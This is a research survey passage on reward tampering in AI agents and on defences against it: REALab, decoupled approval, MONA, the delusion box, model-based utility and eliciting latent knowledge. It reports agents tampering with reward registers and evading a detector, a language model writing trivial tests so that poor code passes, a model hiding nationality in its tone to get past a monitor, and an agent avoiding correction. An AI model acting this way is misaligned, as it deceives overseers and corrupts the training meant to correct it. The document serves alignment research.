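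Both explanations fit the reports and would keep fitting them however long the game went on. Nik Khah then added a verified record, an independent statement of what one round really paid. In this example, round 5 paid 0 points, as the reporter had announced. The reporter must therefore be honest, so the payouts swapped and C is the new button that pays. If round 5 had paid 1 point, the reporter would be lying and D would pay.

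When the reports do not flip, either nothing has changed, or the payouts have swapped and the reporter is lying to hide it. One verified round is again enough to tell which.

Three large models, each tested on 256 prompts per situation, were good at catching liars. Qwen2.5 72B caught every one, Llama 3.1 70B caught 99.6 percent, and the smaller Qwen2.5 32B caught about 94 percent. They were much worse at clearing honest reporters. The table shows how often each model called an honest reporter a liar:

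| Model | Nothing had changed | The payouts had swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 58% (discounted) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% (discounted) | 48% (discounted) |

Nik Khah discounts three of these figures under rules set before the test. Some prompts printed the answer outright, and if a model scored below 90 percent on those, its result did not count because it might have misread the task. With the answer printed, Qwen 72B scored 88.7 percent and Llama 74.2 percent when the payouts had swapped, so the 58 and 48 percent figures do not count. Llama's 26 percent does not count because Llama did worse with both the printed answer and the record than with the record alone, although the extra information should have helped. The rules did not specify whether to apply them to each situation separately, and a more lenient reading would keep all three figures.

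The 38 percent figure holds under the strict reading. Qwen 72B answered every prompt correctly in that situation when the answer was printed, so it could read the task. It also cleared honest reporters about 35 percentage points less often when the record verified round 6 than when it verified round 5, although the choice of round should not have mattered.

The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. A model that could work through the rounds might do much better, and all of these models date from 2024, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The models rejected a reporter that the evidence supported, which is the opposite of the mistake made by agents that trusted false receipts.

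As with Horizon's shortfalls, false accusations can outnumber correct ones when real faults are rare. If one reporter in 100 is faulty, a model that catches it but also accuses 38 percent of the other 99 will make about 39 accusations, and only one will be right. If a developer let the model reverse the rewards from every reporter it accused, the reversals would corrupt far more rewards than they repaired.

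However, the models tested here did not usually act on their accusations. Nik Khah asked them separately which new button gave a reward. In games where the two Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they picked the right button only 12 to 20 percent of the time and mostly chose the one the liar had recommended.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

The players in that game could not influence the reporter. Most simulated training environments also keep the reward out of the agent's reach, so they can't be used to test whether an agent would tamper with it. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated 3D world with no protected reward channel. Every reward or other signal the agent learns from passes through a register, a physical object inside the world.

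The main kind of register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them represents a number. Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the reward is 1. The system puts the second block at position 1, and the agent reads the difference, 1. If the agent pushes the second block to position 10, it reads 10, but the system corrects the block's position when it records the next reward. If the agent instead pushes the base block to position −9, it also reads 10, and every later reading will be 9 too high, because the system keeps placing the second block relative to the base block's original position. The simulator stores the true reward separately and uses it to evaluate the agent.

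In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in this world to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning tampered with the register in 78 percent of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent with a secure reward channel.

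The researchers also tried penalising tampering. They trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by a separate standard agent. They then used it to train a new agent, penalising the agent and ending the episode whenever the detector identified tampering with high confidence. The new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes and evaded the detector in 46 percent. Arbital describes this problem with adding a second signal to guard the first.

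### Approval for an action the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues instead changed the training method, to one they call decoupled approval. A supervisor gives each possible action an approval score that takes its long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries to maximise only the next score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its score.

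Suppose an agent chooses equally often between working, which has a true approval of 1, and tampering, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score to arrive.

| | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

With ordinary approval, training credits the inflated score to the tampering that caused it. With decoupled approval, training credits it to whichever action the agent happened to ask about, so both averages rise by 5 and working still averages 1 more than tampering. Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly. Tampering has no effect on the average training update if it adds the same amount to the score of every query.

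The experiments were consistent with this:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate was presumably accidental. Most of the improvement over standard training came from switching to approval, which removed the benefit of setting up future opportunities to tamper. Agents with ordinary approval tampered only when they came across a register on their way to the apples. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18 to 6 percent, and from 26 to 12 percent with another learning method, Q-learning.

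The proof fails if tampering raises only the score for tampering, as when a personal assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. In the example above, if tampering adds 10 only when the query is about tampering, its average score is ½ × 10 = 5, compared with 1 for working. If the agent tampers only 5 percent of the time, the average is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the score for working. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their method may remain safe if such actions are rare enough at first, but they have not proved this.

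A more practical difficulty is that the supervisor has to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent never takes. In the experiments, the supervisor was a neural network trained with access to the true rewards. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise.

### Training one step at a time

An action can also corrupt a record indirectly, by making a later false entry possible. Suppose the delivery agent can log a false delivery only after covering the doorstep camera. Covering the camera earns nothing in itself, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives it credit for the reward that follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it changes what each action tries to maximise:

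ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

The agent then has a reason to cover the camera only if the overseer expects this to help deliver parcels. If the overseer sees no benefit in it, the agent has no reason to do it, even if the overseer does not recognise the trick. But MONA does not prevent a false entry that needs no preparation, and the agent still has a reason to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

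Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. An automated judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor programs passed. With MONA, it received lower scores during training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

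In another setting, a model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and its score was about the best possible without that information.

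The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suspect it tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and earn another reward. In the published results, neural-network agents with ordinary training did this in 91.5 percent of episodes. Those trained with MONA never did, and completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

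### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA works only if the forecast doesn't depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with a real outcome. A separate, unchanging copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the model that wrote the summary earned approval when the decision was right. The writing model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through tone.

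Better forecasters could bring back the same problem. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signals and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

MONA therefore protects the agent's training by relying less on records of results and more on an overseer's opinion. That opinion is also distinct from the event itself, and the overseer can overrate or underrate an action. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low forecast, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. MONA would lose nothing if the overseer's forecasts were perfect, but such an overseer would already know how good every move was.

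Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future systems whose strategies people cannot follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most exploits. Developers can compromise by letting the agent look a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead helped agents with poor forecasts complete the task, but looking too far ahead led them to block the camera again.

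Neither method has been tested much since. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced MONA's perfect forecasts with learned ones. One simple model predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to blocking the camera, and the agent's reward was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes. Decoupled approval appears to have had no comparable follow-up in 2026.

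That is weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe, because an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to exploit anything. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might teach the agent to do the task or to block the camera.

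## Objectives computed on the agent's model of the world

Decoupled approval and MONA change how training gives credit for rewards, but designers could also change what the agent values. The agent could use all its readings to infer the state of the world, and score its plans by the states it expects them to bring about rather than by how high the readings will be. A delivery agent built this way would gain nothing from a picture of a parcel on a doorstep if it knew the picture was fake.

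### The delusion box

This approach developed partly in response to a thought experiment about agents that can deceive themselves. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a program, d, to the box. If the environment produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

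o = d(oᵉ).

At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to produce whatever it likes.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. Each agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, rules out those that contradict its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could carry out this calculation. The agents differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

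A reinforcement-learning agent values the reward, from 0 to 1, that arrives as part of each observation. Let p be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box is real and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p × 1, because a real box can set every reward to 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, even if every world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box once

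p > 1 − p(1 − r̄), or p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work yields 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box by the time p passes two-thirds. If honest work yields 0.9, the agent uses it by the time p passes 91 percent. A higher yield delays the switch but does not prevent it if the agent becomes sure enough of the box.

The goal-seeking agent is less safe than it sounds, because it uses only observations to test whether it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the goal takes ten steps to reach in the world, but four observations in sequence would pass the test. Using the box to fake those observations is worth at least p × 2⁻⁴, and doing the real work is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent will use the box if p is above 2⁻⁶, or about 1.6 percent.

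The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its next observation, so it programs the box to produce monotonous output. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which values observations that rule out possible environments, has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time. It would learn nothing about the world from output it had programmed.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent would not help a delivery company, because an agent whose only goal is to learn has no particular reason to deliver parcels. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent that gets the maximum reward from its delusion box can lose that reward only if its code changes. Under simplified conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

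### Utility on the states of a model

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a different remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent infers a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model. The parcel's location becomes a latent variable, a feature of the world that the agent infers rather than observes directly.

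In Hibbard's example, the agent can set some of its observations directly. The environment is partly random, but observations help predict it, so an agent that overwrites them loses useful information. A delivery agent can face the same choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a parcel on the doorstep is worth 1, and that each trip subtracts 0.2 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. A camera shows the agent whether the parcel is there, and the agent can make a second trip if it is not. The agent can also, without penalty, flip a switch that makes the camera always show a parcel.

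The reward-maximiser receives a reward of 1 if the last image shows a parcel. The model-based agent's utility is the probability its model assigns to the parcel being there.

| Plan | Chance the last image shows a parcel | Chance the parcel is there | Expected cost | Value to the reward-maximiser | Value to the model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, look, and drive again if necessary | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
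| Flip the switch and drive once | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Flip the switch and stay at the depot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The reward-maximiser flips the switch and stays at the depot. The model-based agent leaves the switch alone. Its model includes the fact that the switch produces an image of a parcel whether or not there is one, so after one trip with the switch on, Bayes' rule gives

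P(parcel | image) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9.

That is what the agent believed before it looked. It can't tell whether it needs a second trip, and making one anyway would add only 0.09 to the chance of success, with a penalty of 0.2. The switch has made the agent worse off by 0.07.

This result depends on the agent understanding what the switch does. If it has noticed only that a parcel appears on camera whenever it flips the switch, it might conclude that the switch puts parcels on doorsteps. If it thought this more than about 78 percent likely and could not check, its best plan would be to flip the switch and stay at the depot.

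*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. The comparison understates the difficulty, because a mistake about a pistol soon becomes obvious, whereas the switch would keep producing images that seemed to confirm the agent's mistake.

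Hibbard gave examples of agents that avoid self-delusion, but Everitt and colleagues point out that these establish the result only in specific cases. The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard defines utility by a specification, such as "the variable for a parcel on the customer's doorstep", that the agent later matches to the model. The learned model might contain no variable that fits, or several. Designers could instead use labelled examples to teach the agent which variable to value, but the labels are also records.

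### Judging plans by the present utility function

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) makes a smaller change to the reinforcement-learning agent. Its observation-utility agent predicts the history of actions and observations that a plan would produce, then applies its own utility function to that history instead of trying to maximise the rewards it expects to receive.

Suppose a delivery agent could rewrite the company's scoring program to award a million points for an empty log. A reward-maximiser would make the change because it would predict a score of a million points. An observation-utility agent would apply the current scoring rule to the predicted log, find no deliveries in it, and reject the plan.

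In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski calls the temptation to rewrite the program the "easy problem of wireheading". The word "wireheading" comes from a 1950s experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into their own brains. Demski says that observation-utility agents solve the easy problem. The hard problem arises when the utility function includes an estimate of what people want, because the agent may be able to manipulate the people or the estimate.

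An agent can also forge its observations. In Demski's example, designers train a classifier to recognise successful bridge-building and have an agent pursue whatever the classifier approves. The agent could play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers could add such tricks to the training data, labelled as failures, but they would have to foresee every trick, and the agent may keep learning after the classifier has stopped.

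A utility function on histories must also assign a value to a history that stops. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine this problem for a generalised version of AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities of all possible next observations might add up to, say, 0.9. The missing 0.1 can be interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as complete ignorance of what comes next, and they work out how to compute expected utility on that basis.

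Defining utility over histories lets designers reward much more than a number in a reward channel. This alone does not define the objective over events, because a history is still a record of actions and observations. Since the history includes the agent's actions, a utility function could penalise switching on a delusion box, but only if the designer knew which actions did that.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

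Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering that these proposals address. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward, for example by rewriting the scoring program, or interferes with the feedback meant to correct it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the rule alone and falsifies the information, for example by showing the camera a video.

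They illustrate the first with a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1.

In a causal diagram of this grid, the path the designers want runs from the action to the positions of the objects to the reward. Another path runs from the action to the later reward function to the reward. A standard agent can exploit that path, because it maximises

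R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + …,

where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ is whatever reward function is then in place. It sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.

The remedy is to judge all future states by the present function, Θ₀:

R(S₁; Θ₀) + R(S₂; Θ₀) + ….

The agent cannot alter Θ₀, because that function was in place before the agent acted. But if the agent takes its own future behaviour into account, changing the later function can still affect the state by changing the agent's later actions. The agent therefore has a reason to preserve its present function. On the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

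Everitt and colleagues remove this path by having the agent plan as if it would always act on its present reward function. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction. It gathers diamonds and lets the user correct it. But it also has no reason to protect a good reward function from an accident. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate.

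Another remedy treats the designers' intended reward function as a latent variable and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Such an agent plans ahead for corrections and generally welcomes them. But the designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, and the agent can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intended rewards. The agent may also value information enough to interrogate the user by force.

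None of this prevents input tampering. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping small pictures to a camera lens. The action then affects the reward by changing the image. Judging the plan by the current reward function doesn't help, because that function also gives a high reward for an image full of fake diamonds.

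An agent that tapes over its own camera can't see where it is going, which gives it some reason not to. That reason disappears if the reward function uses a separate camera. A company that installs a second camera only for scoring may therefore make tampering more attractive, unless it also keeps the agent away from that camera.

### Rewards computed on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues address input tampering by adapting Hibbard's proposal so that the reward function receives the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead of its latest observation. In the diagram, the action can still affect the reward through the lens and the image, but this path now passes through the agent's beliefs. Whether tampering increases the reward therefore depends on how the agent updates its beliefs.

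Bayesian updating removes the incentive in the simplest case. Let A be the action, O the observation and E the event, equal to 1 if the parcel is on the doorstep. Averaged over the observations the agent expects,

average of P(E = 1 | O, A) = P(E = 1 | A).

An agent therefore cannot expect to raise its belief that an event happened just by changing what it will see; it has to make the event more likely. In the delivery example, if the camera is accurate, the agent's belief after one trip is 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9. With the switch on, the belief is always 0.9.

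This works if the reward rises in direct proportion to the belief, but other reward rules can bring the temptation back. Suppose the company gives the agent a reward of 1 if it ends up at least 95 percent sure of delivery, and nothing otherwise. An agent that is already 96 percent sure is certain to get the reward if it doesn't look. If it looks, it has a 4 percent chance of finding the doorstep empty and losing the reward, so it does better by blinding itself.

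The reward function must also match the way the agent stores its beliefs. One version of the agent might store 90 percent confidence in delivery as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would then reward the later one for the opposite behaviour. An agent might also corrupt its own model to produce beliefs that earn high reward. Everitt and colleagues address this by having the agent judge its plans with its current model, the same approach they take with the reward function.

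Observations must sometimes reveal whether the task has succeeded. If nothing the agent could observe depended on whether the parcel had arrived, representing the parcel would not help a model trained to predict observations. This condition holds on the grid because the agent sees clearly before it tampers and can clear the lens afterwards.

In principle, a reward function that reads the full history could do everything that one based on beliefs can do. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based function could even reward one exact sequence of moves and nothing else, but a designer who knew that sequence could program the agent to follow it. Beliefs are useful because they condense a long history into what the agent needs for planning. Everitt and colleagues left the question of which kind of reward function is easier to build to later experiments.

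### When the agent's concepts change

A utility function defined on a model may stop making sense when the agent adopts a better model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. In one example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, and perhaps do not appear at all, so the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

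Something similar could happen to a delivery agent whose map divides a town into squares and whose goal is to get the parcel into the customer's square. A more detailed map might show that the square contains a block of flats with forty front doors.

An agent that values only its observations avoids such crises, because its possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects that solution because designers care about the outside world and the agent may manipulate its observations. De Blanc instead proposes translating the old utility function into the new model. With a good translation, the agent can translate a state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate that result back, and get an answer close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations.

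De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A program searched for a translation from ten random starting points, and the best translation it found matched the two ends correctly. It matched the new middle cell to the old second and third cells with a probability of about one-half each. The agent's goal became the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

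The right-hand end was an easy case because the agent can see when it is there. If the goal had been the old second cell, the same translation would assign utility 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the new middle cell. The designer may or may not have wanted that. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, suited only to a certain class of models and too slow for large ones.

Demski suggests keeping the original examples of success and failure and relearning the goal from them whenever the model changes. This would keep the goal correct for cases like those in the examples. But if every example showed delivery to a house, the agent would still have to guess what counts as delivery to a flat.

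### Whether trained systems pursue reward

The delusion-box argument concerns agents defined to maximise expected reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with rewards does not generally produce such agents. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser if it reliably chose the reward over the pizza.

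In the training methods Turner has in mind, reward is a number that a training program uses to make recent actions more or less likely. The agent need not represent or value that number. If the agent never entered a delusion box during training, it was never rewarded for doing so, so training has not directly made entering one more likely. A model that cheats on a programming test may simply have learned a bad way to write programs.

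Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan with an explicit model, so it doesn't cover systems that search for plans with high predicted reward. The argument is also weaker for agents that come across tampering while they are still learning. In REALab, standard agents learned to move the blocks that carried their rewards, and within that world they behaved much like reward optimisers. But they may have learned only a habit of pushing blocks, which might not carry over to a new way of obtaining reward.

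A system trained by a model-free method could also learn to plan internally, and might then plan for reward. Turner's definition allows for this because it depends on the choices an agent makes, not on its internal workings. In 2026 slides on what reward corresponds to in people and animals, de Font Reaulx describes a related tension. Reward has to be simple enough to provide innate learning signals, but it is also supposed to be what an agent tries to achieve, and one thing may not be able to do both.

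If Turner is right, the delusion box is less of a threat to many trained systems, but the proposed remedies are less reliable. A developer who computes rewards from beliefs about parcels may still get an agent that pursues something else that correlated with those rewards in training. Everitt and colleagues exclude this possibility by considering only the objective that designers set.

An agent can learn a model of its environment even through model-free training. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, however its developers trained it. They extract the model by giving the agent a series of choices between two incompatible goals. Each choice indicates which goal the agent is more likely to achieve, and together the choices yield an estimate of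 how likely each action is to lead to each state.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, n the number of goals in the longest sequence the agent can handle, and δ its highest failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an even chance (P = 0.5) and a failure rate of 10 percent, the error is at most about 24 percentage points if the agent can handle 11 goals in sequence, and about 7 points if it can handle 101. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract a useful estimate from the choices of agents that are good only at achieving immediate results.

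This makes it more plausible that capable agents have a model on which designers could define an objective. But the proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment, so it does not cover cases where a camera shows a parcel that is not there. A model that predicts the result of each action also does not identify which of its states the designers would count as a delivery.

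## The vault and the cameras: learning which event the labels stand for

Designers usually indicate which part of an agent's model matters to them by supplying labels, such as a button press whenever someone sees a parcel on the right doorstep. But a label has several causes, including the parcel, its camera image, and the person's belief that the parcel is there. An agent that learns to pursue the image or the belief will do well until the image or belief no longer matches where the parcel is.

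### Apricots during training and afterwards

In the apricot problem from Arbital, the designers restrict the agent's actions early in training, for instance by capping every output at 0.5, and later lift the restriction. Let E be 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if not, and let R be the reward that an observer sends by pressing a button. Some features of the environment stay at zero as long as the cap is in place. Let F be one of them, equal to 1 if the agent is holding down the button. The reward rule might then be

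R = 1 if E = 1 or F = 1, and otherwise 0.

While F stays at 0, R equals E. Once the designers lift the cap, the agent can set F to 1 by holding down a button, which is easier than finding an apricot.

A solution has to let the agent use its wider range of action to supply apricots more effectively. Switching off the agent's learning after training would prevent new tricks, but it would also prevent the agent from learning new skills. Designers also can't test a solution with a camera that is always accurate, because an agent that pursued only pictures of apricots would pass every test.

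One approach is to identify the cause of the labels. The agent would first watch without interfering, and an algorithm would pick out E as what the reward was meant to track. The agent would then pursue E, even after it became able to tamper with the button and the camera. Arbital suggests starting with environments that fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model that draws variables as nodes and the dependencies between them as arrows. It does not supply the algorithm.

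The main difficulty is that the apricot is only one link in a chain:

apricot → camera image → observer's belief → button → reward.

While nothing interferes, every link predicts the reward equally well, so something besides predictive accuracy must lead the algorithm to settle on the apricot. *Half-baked idea*, an informal online proposal, suggests a criterion for a similar case, in which an AI watches a room full of animals through a camera. The AI would look for the model of the world that contains the most objects behaving like the ones on the screen. Most animals never appear on the screen, so a model of animals should contain more such objects than a model of pixels. The proposal doesn't work out how to stop the AI from inventing extra objects, and one commenter objected that the AI might settle on atoms or cells instead.

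The other approach is to teach the agent not to tamper. The designers repeatedly expand what the agent can do, each time making possible a new trick for getting reward without an apricot. In the early rounds, they give the agent an extra signal whenever it uses a trick. In the later rounds, they turn the signal off and test whether the agent still avoids tricks that are new to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, comments in the entry that this would be easier to try with existing software, but he doubts that it addresses the underlying problem. The agent might learn only to avoid one kind of interference by itself. If somebody else started tampering with the button, Yudkowsky would be more hopeful that an agent whose goal was apricots would keep supplying them. Similarly, a courier trained never to forge log entries may still not care whether parcels arrive.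 Yudkowsky still considers the approach worth trying because, at best, the agent would learn to identify the cause as a way of avoiding the tricks.

### A diamond on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence of actions with the highest predicted rating.

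Many possible action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief and another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the footage could look the same. Extra cameras help only if the system cannot fool them all, just as extra confirmations help an auditor only if their sources are independent. Christiano and colleagues also consider it dangerous to rely on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

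"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using what the predictor has already worked out. If the predictor is correct that the camera will show a diamond after a swap, its internal calculations must somehow reflect the swap. Designers could therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell exactly what happened.

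Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's calculations into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude from them.

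| What happens | What the camera shows | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it and clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | A crooked photo of a diamond | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | Diamond | No reliable label | Gone | Safe |

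The reporters differ only in the bottom row, where people cannot supply a correct label. If the system chooses its plans using the human simulator's answers, it again has a reason to fool the camera.

Adding more easy cases does not help. Each reporter gives the right label in every one of them, so after n labels

P(labels | translator) / P(labels | simulator) = 1ⁿ / 1ⁿ = 1.

Even a million correct labels would not change the odds between the two reporters. But if people mislabel 20 of 10,000 cases and the simulator predicts those mistakes, it will match all 10,000 labels while the translator matches 9,980, so training would favour the simulator.

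### Labels from people who know more

Designers could try to get correct labels for harder cases. In one strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the footage is genuine. The operator labels the case correctly, so a reporter that simulates the observer gives an answer that contradicts the label.

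But another bad reporter would get it right by simulating a much more thorough person, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would fail only when the system used an attack that no person could have thought of, such as corrupting the computer's memory through an effect in transistors that physicists have not discovered.

AI assistants could help people understand enough to label those attacks too. But training a network to predict footage may take much less computing power than training an assistant that can explain everything the network has learned. In that case, the vault system could use knowledge that the assistant had not yet explained.

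A more speculative strategy skips the explanations. A program would search for the change to people's model of the world that most improves their predictions of the footage, and people would then label cases using the improved model. But the model that predicts best may not contain anything people recognise as a diamond, and then they could not use it to label whether the diamond is safe. A similar problem arises for De Blanc's agent when its new model no longer contains the objects in its goal.

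Each strategy would let the reporter reveal more kinds of tampering, which would be valuable in practice. Christiano and colleagues still reject all three, because they reject any strategy once they find a plausible case in which it fails. Critics can reasonably object that this standard is too strict, because a real network might learn direct translation anyway. ARC itself found that plausible, since the predictor has already done most of the computation it requires. ARC replies that a method which depends on people keeping up with an AI system may fail soon after the system overtakes them, perhaps without warning.

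The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a strategy that uses pairs of imagined worlds. The diamond is safe in one world, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The footage is identical, so the human simulator must give the same answer in both, whereas the translator can give different ones. Designers could therefore reward reporters whose answers differ, but a reporter could also earn that reward by responding to an irrelevant fact that differed between the worlds, such as the temperature of a wire.

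### When the model has no matching variable

The vault report deals with questions that have clear answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what happens when nothing in the world matches the thing a person cares about. For example, someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they are. An AI system could not fulfill this wish, because ghosts don't exist.

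Ghosts are an extreme example of something general. People see light and hear sound, but they care about trees, houses and other people, all of which they infer. In the language of statistics, what people value is a function u of latent variables X in their own models of the world. A person chooses the action that maximises

the expected value of u(X), given the action,

but wants u(X) itself to be high. The person may never learn whether it is. Someone can hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.

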